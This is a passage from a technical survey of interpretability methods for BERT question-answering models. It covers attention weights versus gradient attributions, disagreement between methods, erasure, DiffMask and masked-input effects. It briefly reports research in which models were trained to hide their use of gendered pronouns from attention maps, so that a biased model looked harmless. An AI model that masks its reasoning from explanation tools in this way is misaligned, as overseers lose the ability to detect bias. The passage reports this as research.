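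Models trained with different seeds may really work differently, so disagreement between their explanations does not prove that a method is unfaithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model among many equally good ones. Instability in single words also may not affect the layer-role study, which counts categories over many questions. If one model's top five includes "disastrous" and another's includes "financial", the share of answer words is the same. The fall in question words has now appeared in two fine-tuned models on each of two datasets, which is some evidence that it persists when the seed changes.

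However, both studies started from the same pretrained checkpoint, and that checkpoint may be unusual. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. After fine-tuning, the original checkpoint did worse on SQuAD than all 25 new models, and on SQuAD 2.0 the estimated gap was 1.9 to 2.9 points. Its lower scores are at least partly due to the training recipe rather than chance, since the new models trained for twice as many steps, and versions stopped at the original number of steps matched the original checkpoint on SQuAD.

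Pretraining seeds also affected behaviour in ways that average accuracy did not show. In a test of how models link pronouns to occupations, accuracy was fairly constant (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation between the models' gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. On a set of sentence pairs designed so that simple word-matching rules fail, two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88.3% of the examples, while two from different runs agreed on 81.9%.

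These 25 public checkpoints would allow a proper test of the layer roles. One could fine-tune each on SQuAD several times, compute the change in the share of question words between the first and last layers, and see how widely it varies. Sellam and colleagues provide a statistical procedure for such cases, the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the pretraining seeds and the test examples. Leaving out either source of variation can make a result look too certain. In one of their comparisons, the p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both, but 0.005 with only the seeds and 0.053 with only the examples.

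No one appears to have published this test, or any other repetition of the layer-role study since Chhablani's. The closest later work, *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), identifies a few attention heads in Vicuna and Llama 3 that attend mostly to the answer span in the passage. However, these are generative models, unlike BERT, and the paper does not measure how the importance of question, answer and context words changes from layer to layer.

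## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights became a popular form of explanation because the model already computes them for every prediction, and each one is a single number linking two tokens. Integrated Gradients, by comparison, needs a baseline, a path and dozens of gradient computations. However, an attention weight describes only part of what an attention head does, and from 2019 on researchers argued over whether attention explains predictions at all. Most of their experiments used older networks than BERT, and few involved question answering.

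### How a weight is computed

Suppose a head is updating "to" at position 13, the first token of the answer in the running example. It multiplies that token's hidden state by a learned matrix to get a query vector, and multiplies each token's hidden state by another learned matrix to get that token's key vector. Each token's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. In BERT-base these vectors have 64 entries, so the divisor is 8. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

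The head then transforms each token's hidden state xⱼ with further learned matrices into a vector f(xⱼ) and adds these vectors up, each multiplied by its weight aᵢⱼ:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Token j therefore adds aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the output, which depends on the length of f(xⱼ) as well as on the weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the norm of this product instead of the weight alone. The table uses invented numbers for a three-token sequence, with dot products of 16, 8 and 0.

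| Token | Score | Attention weight | Norm of f(x) | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| important | 1.0 | 0.245 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| us | 0.0 | 0.090 | 4.0 | 0.36 |

The separator has two thirds of the weight but adds the least to the output. Its weight still affects the output indirectly by leaving less for the other tokens. Without the separator, "important" would have a weight of 0.73 and a contribution of 2.92. A large weight on a short vector therefore mostly reduces the size of the head's output.

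Kobayashi and colleagues ran the pretrained BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. As earlier studies had found, the CLS token, separators, commas and full stops received very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector norm was −0.69, so the heads that gave them the most weight tended to give them the shortest vectors. This supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator as a way of doing nothing when they have no relevant information to add. It would also explain why changing the separator's weights had hardly affected BERT's word predictions.

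For all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06, so weights on ordinary words are not systematically cancelled out. BERT gives frequent words shorter vectors (the correlation between a word's frequency rank and the norm of its vector was 0.75), but the attention weights show almost no such pattern. An attention map can therefore make "the" look as important as a rare name when it adds much less. The experiment covered only pretrained BERT, and Kobayashi and colleagues left fine-tuned models for later work.

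### Attention maps for SQuAD

In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a seminar report from Saarland University, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) tried to follow attention through a BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. They used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back from the output. They scored every token in every layer, with the most probable start and end words as the outputs to explain.

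Arkhangelskaia and Dutta base their account of the layers on one displayed question, "When did Beyonce start becoming popular?", with the answer "late 1990s". The separators score highest in the first layers, followed by punctuation and then by words related to the question. "Beyonce" has a high score up to layer 4, loses it in layer 5 and regains it in the last layers. At the output, only the answer tokens stand out. They interpret the return of "Beyonce" as a check of the answer against the question.

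The heatmaps don't show whether a high score comes from such a check or from something else. The return of the question word is also contrary to the average trend in the study by Ramnath and colleagues, where question words lost about half of their share by the last layer. The report announces a clustering of many questions but presents no clusters, so the example remains a hypothesis about one question. The report also treats the scores as amounts of attention, although a negative DeepLIFT score means that a token counted against the answer, not that its attention weight was low. The two researchers had to rewrite DeepLIFT's backward pass for BERT and report no separate test of their version.

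Captum's second BERT tutorial compares attention weights with attributions for the question "What is important to us?". In the last layer, the weights are large along the diagonal (each token attending to itself) and on the separator, and the tutorial concludes that they are not trustworthy measures of importance. It then attributes the output to the attention matrices using layer conductance, a method related to Integrated Gradients that measures how much of the change in the output passes through a given part of the network. The separator and the diagonal don't stand out in these attributions. For the start of the answer, four heads strongly link "what" with "it", and another links "important" with "to". For the end, one head links "humans" with "kinds".

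The tutorial calls these attributions more meaningful than either the attention matrices or vector norms. That is a judgement of plausibility, since the tutorial does not test the links by removing them and measuring the effect. Part of the contrast may come from the baseline, which replaces the words with padding tokens but leaves CLS and the separators in place. Conductance credits only what changes between the baseline and the real input, so if a head attends to the separator in both cases, that link gets little credit, however much it matters.

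### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer just before the output.

Their question answering data were the first three bAbI tasks, which require one, two or three supporting facts, and a set of CNN news articles. In the CNN task, the model fills a gap in a sentence by choosing one of the people, places or organisations in the article, whose names the dataset replaces with anonymous labels. For each question they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. The table shows the average rank agreement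 (Kendall's tau) between the attention ranking and each of the other two. The last column is for a much simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leaving words out | Simple network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
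| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

In the BiLSTM, attention agreed weakly with the two other measures, and less than on most of the text classification tasks, where tau was typically around 0.4. Those two measures generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. But the BiLSTM answered only 48% of the two-fact questions and 64% of the CNN questions correctly, and the simple networks, which showed higher agreement, did markedly worse on question answering.

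To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times per example. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. They allowed at most 0.05 of the probability to move between answers in question answering, and at most 0.01 between classes in classification. In many classification examples, they found nearly opposite attention maps that gave the same prediction. For example, a model could classify a film review as negative whether most of the weight was on "waste" or on "was".

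This evidence is weaker for question answering. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that randomly shuffling the attention weights tended to change the predictions on the CNN dataset. They add that the published adversarial examples for question answering moved the attention to another occurrence of the correct word. If a passage names the right person twice, highlighting the second mention instead of the first gives almost the same explanation.

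Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They tested models that classify reviews and questions into five or ten categories, but did not test question answering.

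Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the documents neither removal changed the decision of the researchers' main model. They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. Some documents needed fewer removals when weights were ranked by gradient, and others when they were ranked by attention. In every model that mixed information between words, the first group was at least 1.6 times as large as the second. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

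Both studies thus point to the mixing of information between words as the cause. After mixing, the vector at "important" also carries information about other words, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone. This argument applies with more force to BERT, which mixes the whole sequence again in each of its 12 layers. However, the studies' numerical results don't carry over to BERT. In these BiLSTMs, one set of weights determines how the words' vectors combine into the prediction. BERT-base has 144 heads, and changing the weights in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Serrano and Smith warn that models with several heads or with self-attention may behave differently, and BERT has both.

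Their decision-flip test would also need to change before use on SQuAD. A flip from "sports" to "politics" is a large change in a classifier's output, but a span head can move from "to include" to "include" after a trivial disturbance. The drop in the start and end scores would be a better measure.

### The case for the defence

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment that swapped the attention weights. A trained model computes these weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand, one example at a time, shows that the last layer could produce the same output from other weights, but not that any trained model would. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on binary text classification, leaving question answering to future work.

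One test fixes all attention weights at the same value and retrains the model. On news topics, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learned attention contributed little there for an explanation to describe. On medical notes about diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains eight models with different random seeds to measure how much attention varies with the seed alone. For notes on patients without diabetes, attention varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention maps looked much less remarkable.

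The other two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. They succeeded to a considerable extent. On long film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, as good as the original, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 between the two attention maps (the maximum on their scale is 0.69). Then they gave fixed attention weights to a small network that sees each word in isolation, and measured how well it could classify the texts (F1):

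| Weights given to the small network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped most on three of the four datasets. The imitating model's weights did better than equal weights on both sets of medical notes but much worse on both sets of film texts. Ordinary attention evidently picks out words that are informative about the task. This is weaker than faithfulness, because a word can be informative in general without being what this model used for this text. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly consider attention usable as a plausible explanation, but warn researchers who want the "one true,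 faithful" account.

In 2020, Danish Pruthi and other researchers trained models to put very little attention on chosen words, such as gendered pronouns, while still using them for predictions. This made a biased model look harmless. Another team repeated the work for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020 and got broadly the same main result.

### When two methods disagree

Jain and Wallace used gradients and word removal as a standard in their correlation test, though they stressed that neither is a ground truth. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, asked whether such a standard exists. They compared attention with five attribution methods on DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, using two datasets of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per input token. The table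 gives the range of average Kendall's tau across the five datasets.

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

On DistilBERT, the attribution methods disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with attention. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, disagree. Only methods with a common implementation, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, agree moderately (0.39 to 0.55). Arkhangelskaia and Dutta chose DeepLIFT partly because it was supposed to be a faster and better approximation of Integrated Gradients, but it is a poor approximation on a BERT-style model, at least for these classification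 tasks.

If attention weights and Integrated Gradients rank the words differently, one or both could be wrong. The rankings may also differ because the methods measure different things. Attention weights describe how a head mixed its vectors, while Integrated Gradients describes how the output differs from the output for a baseline. More than one ranking could also be reasonable if the text contains several clues that are each sufficient for the answer. Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, if either is, but it is a reason to test both against the model.

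Kendall's tau can be low even when two methods agree on the most important word, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose one method ranks five words A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them A, E, D, C, B. Both put A first, but they agree on only four of the ten pairs, so tau is −0.2. In one of Neely's examples, almost all methods highlighted the word "technically" in a film review, yet the average tau was 0.01. This matters more in question answering, where most of a passage is irrelevant and the order of the irrelevant words is close to arbitrary. Comparing only the top words would reduce the noise, but the result would then depend on how many words are compared.

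Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by its agreement with other explanation methods. They suggest trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the intended use. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, this replaces a poor test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility.

### Attributing predictions to attention links

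Vector norms correct for the length of what a head adds, but not for its direction. A long vector can push the start score up, push it down or leave it unchanged. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, addressed this by applying Integrated Gradients to the attention weights themselves. If A stands for all attention weights in a layer and Aₕ for those of head h, the scores for that head are

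Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one and F is the model's output. The path starts with no attention in the layer and scales all its weights up together to their real values. In the three-token example, imagine that the start score rises by 2 for each unit of weight on "important" and falls by 3 for each unit on "us", at every point on the path. Then the link to "important" scores 0.245 × 2 = 0.49 and the link to "us" scores 0.090 × −3 = −0.27. The norms gave both a positive contribution.

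Hao and colleagues used 20 steps, which takes about a second for 128 tokens. In an example where BERT judges that two sentences contradict each other, the separator has large attention weights but small attribution scores. The links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other have the highest attribution scores.

They also tested the method by ranking the heads in each layer by score and switching some off. Accuracy collapsed when they removed just the top two heads per layer, but the model still performed well when they kept only those two. The effect was much weaker when they ranked the heads by average attention weight instead. This is better evidence than a convincing heatmap. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need checking by this kind of test, called ablation (removing a component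 and measuring the effect). However, the test validates the ranking of whole heads and doesn't show that a particular link between two words matters.

Like other straight paths from zero, this one passes through values that never occur in a working model. Halfway along it, the weights for each token add up to 0.5. The experiments also covered only classification. The important heads were much the same for three datasets of sentence pairs but different for film reviews, so there is little reason to expect the same heads to matter for SQuAD. Other researchers have since extended the method across layers and tested it on edited questions.

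Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, applied both attention weights and this kind of attribution to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test without a passage. The test is built from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations such as "birds are found in the countryside". The model scores each of five candidate answers from the CLS token, so training doesn't directly reward a link between "countryside" and "bird". For each head, Cui and colleagues counted how often the answer's strongest link to any question word was to the related concept, which would happen 10.5% of the time by chance.

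Before fine-tuning, the average over all 144 heads was 12.4%, and the best head reached 46.8%. After fine-tuning, these rose to 17.4% and 49.2%. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates a score, but with 1,147 questions, luck alone could not explain a result near 50%. The baseline is a bigger problem because it treats all question words as equally likely, so a head that simply attends more to nouns than to words like "the" would beat it without any relevant knowledge. Cui and colleagues found that the related concept was the question word that most often co-occurs with the answer in Wikipedia in only 1.85% of cases, which makes co-occurrence alone an unlikely explanation.

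They also report that stronger links correlate with more accurate predictions, and conclude that BERT uses commonsense knowledge to answer. The attributions measure an effect on the output, so they support this conclusion better than the weights do. The correlation with accuracy could arise simply because easy questions have both strong links and correct answers.

### Why attention does better in translation

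A recent result seems to favour attention over gradients. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, 2026) computed maps of which source words mattered for which translated words in two large translation models. They fed these maps into the attention mechanism of a smaller, untrained model and measured how much its translations improved. For translation from German, French and Arabic into English, attention maps were among the three kinds that helped most. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and most other gradient methods gave smaller and less consistent improvements.

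Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-English translation system against word pairs matched by people. Attention weights from the best layer had an error rate of 29.8%, and using norms instead reduced it to 25.0%. Translation is an unusually favorable test for attention because most output words correspond to particular source words, whereas an answer span in SQuAD has no word-by-word counterpart in the question.

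A map can also do well on this test for reasons other than faithfulness. In the main setting, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps using the correct translation, so a map can pass on information about the sentence the small model has to produce. The small model also receives each map through its attention mechanism, which may favour maps that already have the form of attention. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the maps, attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. How well that network reproduced a map's top three words strongly predicted how much the map helped the small model. A map can therefore help because another transformer can use it easily, even if it is not the most accurate record of how the first model translated the sentence.

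## Erasing and masking words

A high attention weight or attribution score for a word does not prove that the model's answer depends on that word. Erasure tests this more directly by removing words from the question or passage, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. The simplest version, leave-one-out, scores each word by how much the answer's probability drops when only that word is removed. Like other methods that change one word at a time, it can miss two clues that are each sufficient, because when one is removed the other still supports the answer. Testing every combination of words would solve this, but even the 26 tokens of the running example have about 67 million combinations.

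### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures behind the earlier comparisons between versions of Integrated Gradients. If m(x) is the probability of the model's original prediction given the full text x, and r stands for the highlighted words, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

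High comprehensiveness suggests the model relied on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency suggests those words are enough for the prediction. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

In the running example, "What is important to us?", the first answer token has a start probability of 0.72. The other probabilities in this table are invented.

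| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what" and both occurrences of "important" | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| The answer itself | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

The second explanation scores better on both measures, although it only identifies the answer. DeYoung and colleagues designed the measures for classification, where the prediction is a label rather than part of the text, and their benchmark does not include SQuAD. A span head can only select words from the passage, so removing the answer makes the original prediction impossible, however the model reached it. Sinha Roy and Kundu used these measures in their SQuAD comparison, so their scores may partly reflect how well each method highlights the answer. Leaving the answer in place in every test would avoid this problem.

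The closest dataset in the benchmark is MultiRC, where a model reads a passage and a question and judges whether a proposed answer is true. The model combined BERT with a recurrent network.

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.029 | 0.081 |

On comprehensiveness, attention is barely better than random scores. LIME does best by far, but the test favors it because LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the text, and the measures alter the text in nearly the same way. LIME's negative sufficiency means the network became more confident when given only the highlighted words.

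### Questions cut to a word or two

Shortly before BERT appeared, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, reversed erasure by removing the least important words first. They used DrQA, a recurrent network trained on SQuAD, and shortened only the question. At each step, their program removed a word with a low gradient-based score, as long as the model still chose exactly the same answer span. It tracked up to five alternative deletions at a time to find the shortest question that preserved that answer.

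The questions shrank to 2.27 words on average. For "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model still answered correctly when given only the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. But on 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, crowdworkers had an F1 of 80.58 with the full question and only 31.72 with the shortened one. They preferred the shortened questions to questions cut at random to the same length only 53.7% of the time.

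In one example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" According to the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The first word removed from the question was "Broncos". Without it, a reader cannot tell which team the question is about, but the model kept answering "Stanford University" with about the same confidence.

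Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to give uncertain outputs on nonsense. They fine-tuned DrQA to give uncertain outputs on the shortened questions. The average length after shortening then rose to 4.97 words, and the crowdworkers' F1 rose to 51.61. The model did no worse on normal questions. Training on randomly shortened questions did not help.

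No one appears to have published the same procedure for BERT on SQuAD. The closest experiment is in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, where Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on several datasets and tested it with incomplete questions. Natural Questions comes from Google searches and TriviaQA from trivia websites. The table shows F1 scores.

| Part of the question given | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
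|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.6 | 73.5 | 58.7 |
| First half | 36.4 | 61.4 | 45.8 |
| First word | 22.8 | 50.3 | 31.8 |
| Nothing | 49.5 | 32.7 | 30.4 |

BERT scores 49.5 on SQuAD with no question because about half of the test questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that always abstained would score about 50. Sen and Saffari also attribute the rise from 22.8 mainly to the unanswerable questions. BERT therefore does need most of the question to answer well on SQuAD 2.0. On Natural Questions, it keeps two thirds of its score when given only the first word of the question, probably because "who" or "when" narrows the choice to a few names or dates. A crude program that returned the first person for "who" and the first date for "when" reached over 40% of BERT's score on four of the five datasets.

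These results neither confirm nor contradict Feng's. Sen and Saffari made the same cuts in every question and counted correct answers, whereas Feng and colleagues searched each question for a fragment that preserved the model's answer. A model can answer incorrectly when given only the first half of a question, yet give its original answer when given some odd pair of words from it.

Related evidence suggests that BERT shares the underlying problem. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues searched for changes to a question's meaning that left BERT-large's answer the same but made it more probable, and they found such cases on SQuAD 2.0. Scores can also stay fairly high when the passage is heavily altered. In Sen and Saffari's tests, shuffling the passage's sentences lowered BERT-base's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 only from 75.6 to 70.5. In *Assessing the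 Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara and Inui (2019) gave a strong model only the content words, and it kept an average of 89.2% of its score across ten datasets.

### Hindsight bias

All these experiments show how little text a model can manage with. De Cao and colleagues call it hindsight bias to conclude from this that the model ignores the rest. Someone who already knows the answer can find a tiny fragment that produces it, although the model had to process the full text to get there.

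Their example is the small digit-counting network on which they also tested Integrated Gradients. Its task here is to detect whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 gives the same output as a sequence with four 8s and two 1s, so erasure discards all the other digits. But the network is more than 99% accurate, which would be impossible without counting.

In question answering, the bias produces an almost empty explanation. When De Cao and colleagues applied erasure to both the question and the passage in the Broncos example, using BERT-large, little more than "Stanford University" remained. That is the only possible answer when no other text is left, so the result doesn't show that the model ignored the question when it had other places to choose from.

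The same doubt applies to Feng's result. DrQA could reach its answer without "Broncos", but it may still have used the word when it was there. Feng and colleagues see the shortened questions as evidence of a flaw in the model. They can be right even though hindsight bias makes these questions weak evidence of how the model handles complete ones. A model that confidently answers the one-word question "did" is badly calibrated, however it handles the full question.

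### How DiffMask works

De Cao and colleagues designed DiffMask (differentiable masking) to avoid this bias. Instead of searching each text for the smallest sufficient fragment, they train small classifiers to predict from the model's own hidden states which words it can do without. The analysed model itself does not change. For a given layer ℓ, the method works as follows:

1. The model reads the full text, and DiffMask collects the hidden states up to layer ℓ.
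2. At each of these layers, a classifier with one hidden layer votes to keep or mask each token. One vote to mask is enough, so the mask zᵢ is the product of the votes, with 1 for keep and 0 for mask.
3. A learned vector b replaces each masked token's input vector xᵢ, giving zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b.
4. The model reads the masked text, and DiffMask compares the new output ŷ with the original output y.

Training adjusts the classifiers and b to

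minimise Σᵢ [zᵢ ≠ 0], subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

The sum counts the tokens that remain, D measures how far the output has moved, and m is the largest movement allowed. In practice, training replaces the strict limit with a penalty that grows when the output moves too far. A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so during training the classifiers sample each vote from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 but otherwise varies smoothly. A token's final score is the probability that its mask is not 0.

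DiffMask's classifiers learn from the whole training set and have to work on new texts. At the input layer, they receive word vectors that contain no information about the rest of the text, so they can mask only words that are dispensable in almost any text. In higher layers, the hidden states may contain enough information to determine that a particular name is irrelevant to the question. DiffMask therefore shows, for each layer, which words the model has enough information to discard.

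A second version masks the hidden states of one layer and reruns only the layers above it. This shows where the model stores the information those layers still need, which may not be at the words that supplied it.

The masking method DiffMask matched the correct scores in the digit test, with a divergence of 0.00. Integrated Gradients and exact erasure each had a divergence of 0.27, and two methods that inject noise instead of removing inputs had divergences of 0.18 and 0.24.

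This is a success, but the test favours DiffMask. DiffMask's scores tend towards 0 or 1, so once it finds the right digits, normalising the scores gives them the equal credit that the test requires. Integrated Gradients can find the same digits and still score worse because it credits them unevenly. In a BERT model, some words probably matter more than others, and nobody knows the correct scores.

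### What DiffMask found on SQuAD

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a 24-layer BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1. In the higher layers, DiffMask masked more than 95% of the tokens, and the model still gave its original answer more than 90% of the time. Sen and Saffari report that the average SQuAD 2.0 question has ten words and the average passage 120, and 5% of that combined length is only six or seven words.

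Conjunctions and prepositions were dispensable almost from the start, while proper nouns usually remained until after layer 14 and punctuation until after layer 17. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model uses punctuation to find sentence boundaries, since it was dispensable in a BERT model that classified film reviews. DiffMask also kept the question's words for more layers than the passage's. In the Broncos example, "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the team stayed, became dispensable only between layers 13 and 16.

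When the model answered wrongly, DiffMask kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was still considering the correct answer. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often DiffMask kept other names or dates that could have been answers. Some wrong answers also overlap with the correct one, as when a model returns part of a name. DiffMask would then keep the shared words because they are part of the model's answer.

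These results may be compatible with the gradient-based study by Ramnath and colleagues, even though question words lost importance towards the upper layers in that study. It scored only words in the passage, so its "question words" were passage words that also occur in the question. A model could stop relying on "Broncos" in the passage while still relying on it in the question. Ramnath and colleagues also used a different model, the 12-layer BERT-base.

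The two studies have similar findings about rival answers. Ramnath and colleagues found that other numbers in the passage stayed important in the last layers for "how many" questions, even when the model answered correctly. DiffMask's result for wrong answers is also consistent with a model that keeps several candidates active until late. The hotel example fits van Aken's account, in which the model matches the question to facts in later layers, better than Ramnath's, in which this happens in the first few, but one example is not enough to settle which is right.

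DiffMask's results also depend on what information its classifiers can extract from the hidden states. The classifiers are a kind of probe, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. If a classifier detects at layer 16 that the hotel is irrelevant, the model may have stopped using the hotel earlier or may still be using it. In the top layers, the hidden states already contain the answer, so the classifiers can use it to choose which words to keep, which is also a kind of hindsight. The few words they keep there, mostly from the question and the answer, are similar to those that exact erasure leaves.

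The limit on how much the output may change is also fairly loose. For SQuAD, De Cao and colleagues allowed a Kullback-Leibler divergence of up to 1, measured with natural logarithms. If the model first gave a start position a probability close to 1, that probability could fall to about 0.37.

The learned vector b is another possible weakness. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks and b to a single film review instead of the whole dataset, DiffMask masked every hidden state in every layer without changing the prediction, because b itself had learned to produce the right output. This is much harder when thousands of texts share one vector, but b may still not be neutral.

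De Cao and colleagues compare DiffMask with other methods on SQuAD only through a few examples. In the Broncos example, DiffMask highlights the question, the word "practice" in both sentences and all the places that could be the answer. The two noise-based methods highlight mostly the answer, and Integrated Gradients shows no clear pattern. DiffMask's highlights look the most sensible, but De Cao and colleagues themselves distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. Later tests on edited questions gave a numerical comparison.

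### Masked text is unlike the training data

Erasure and DiffMask share the basic weakness of interventions: the edited text may be unlike anything in the training data. Earlier critics objected that nobody can then tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar text changed the prediction. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument, because for a particular trained model, removing the words did cause the change. They argue that the important question is whether the result means what people take it to mean.

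In one hypothetical example, a BERT model is fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain how the model classifies "superb", one replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two outputs. But fine-tuning never included the mask token, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random seed, the settings and the model's weights before fine-tuning. The score for "superb" therefore partly reflects these factors, while users expect it to reflect what the model learned from the data.

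Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, but no token can attend to the removed words |
| Mask token | A mask token in place of each removed word |
| Slicing out | A shorter text |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the word's vector |
| Marginalising | Many versions with plausible replacement words, whose predictions are combined |

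They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on sentence pairs and on short film reviews, with ten seeds each, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the text was less familiar to the model. The attention mask and the mask token caused the smallest drops. On the film reviews, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, because a replacement word can look normal and still change the meaning of a review.

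Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every training example that keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the words, so the model sees masked texts during training. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The training also considerably changed the scores of explanation methods. The table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points, on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

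| Method | Ordinary model | After counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Random search tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best score, while parallel local search improves such sets step by step. On the ordinary model, random search beats both established methods. Hase and colleagues attribute the high scores to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to find a deletion that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that a search has found a deletion that disrupts the model rather than the words the model relied on.

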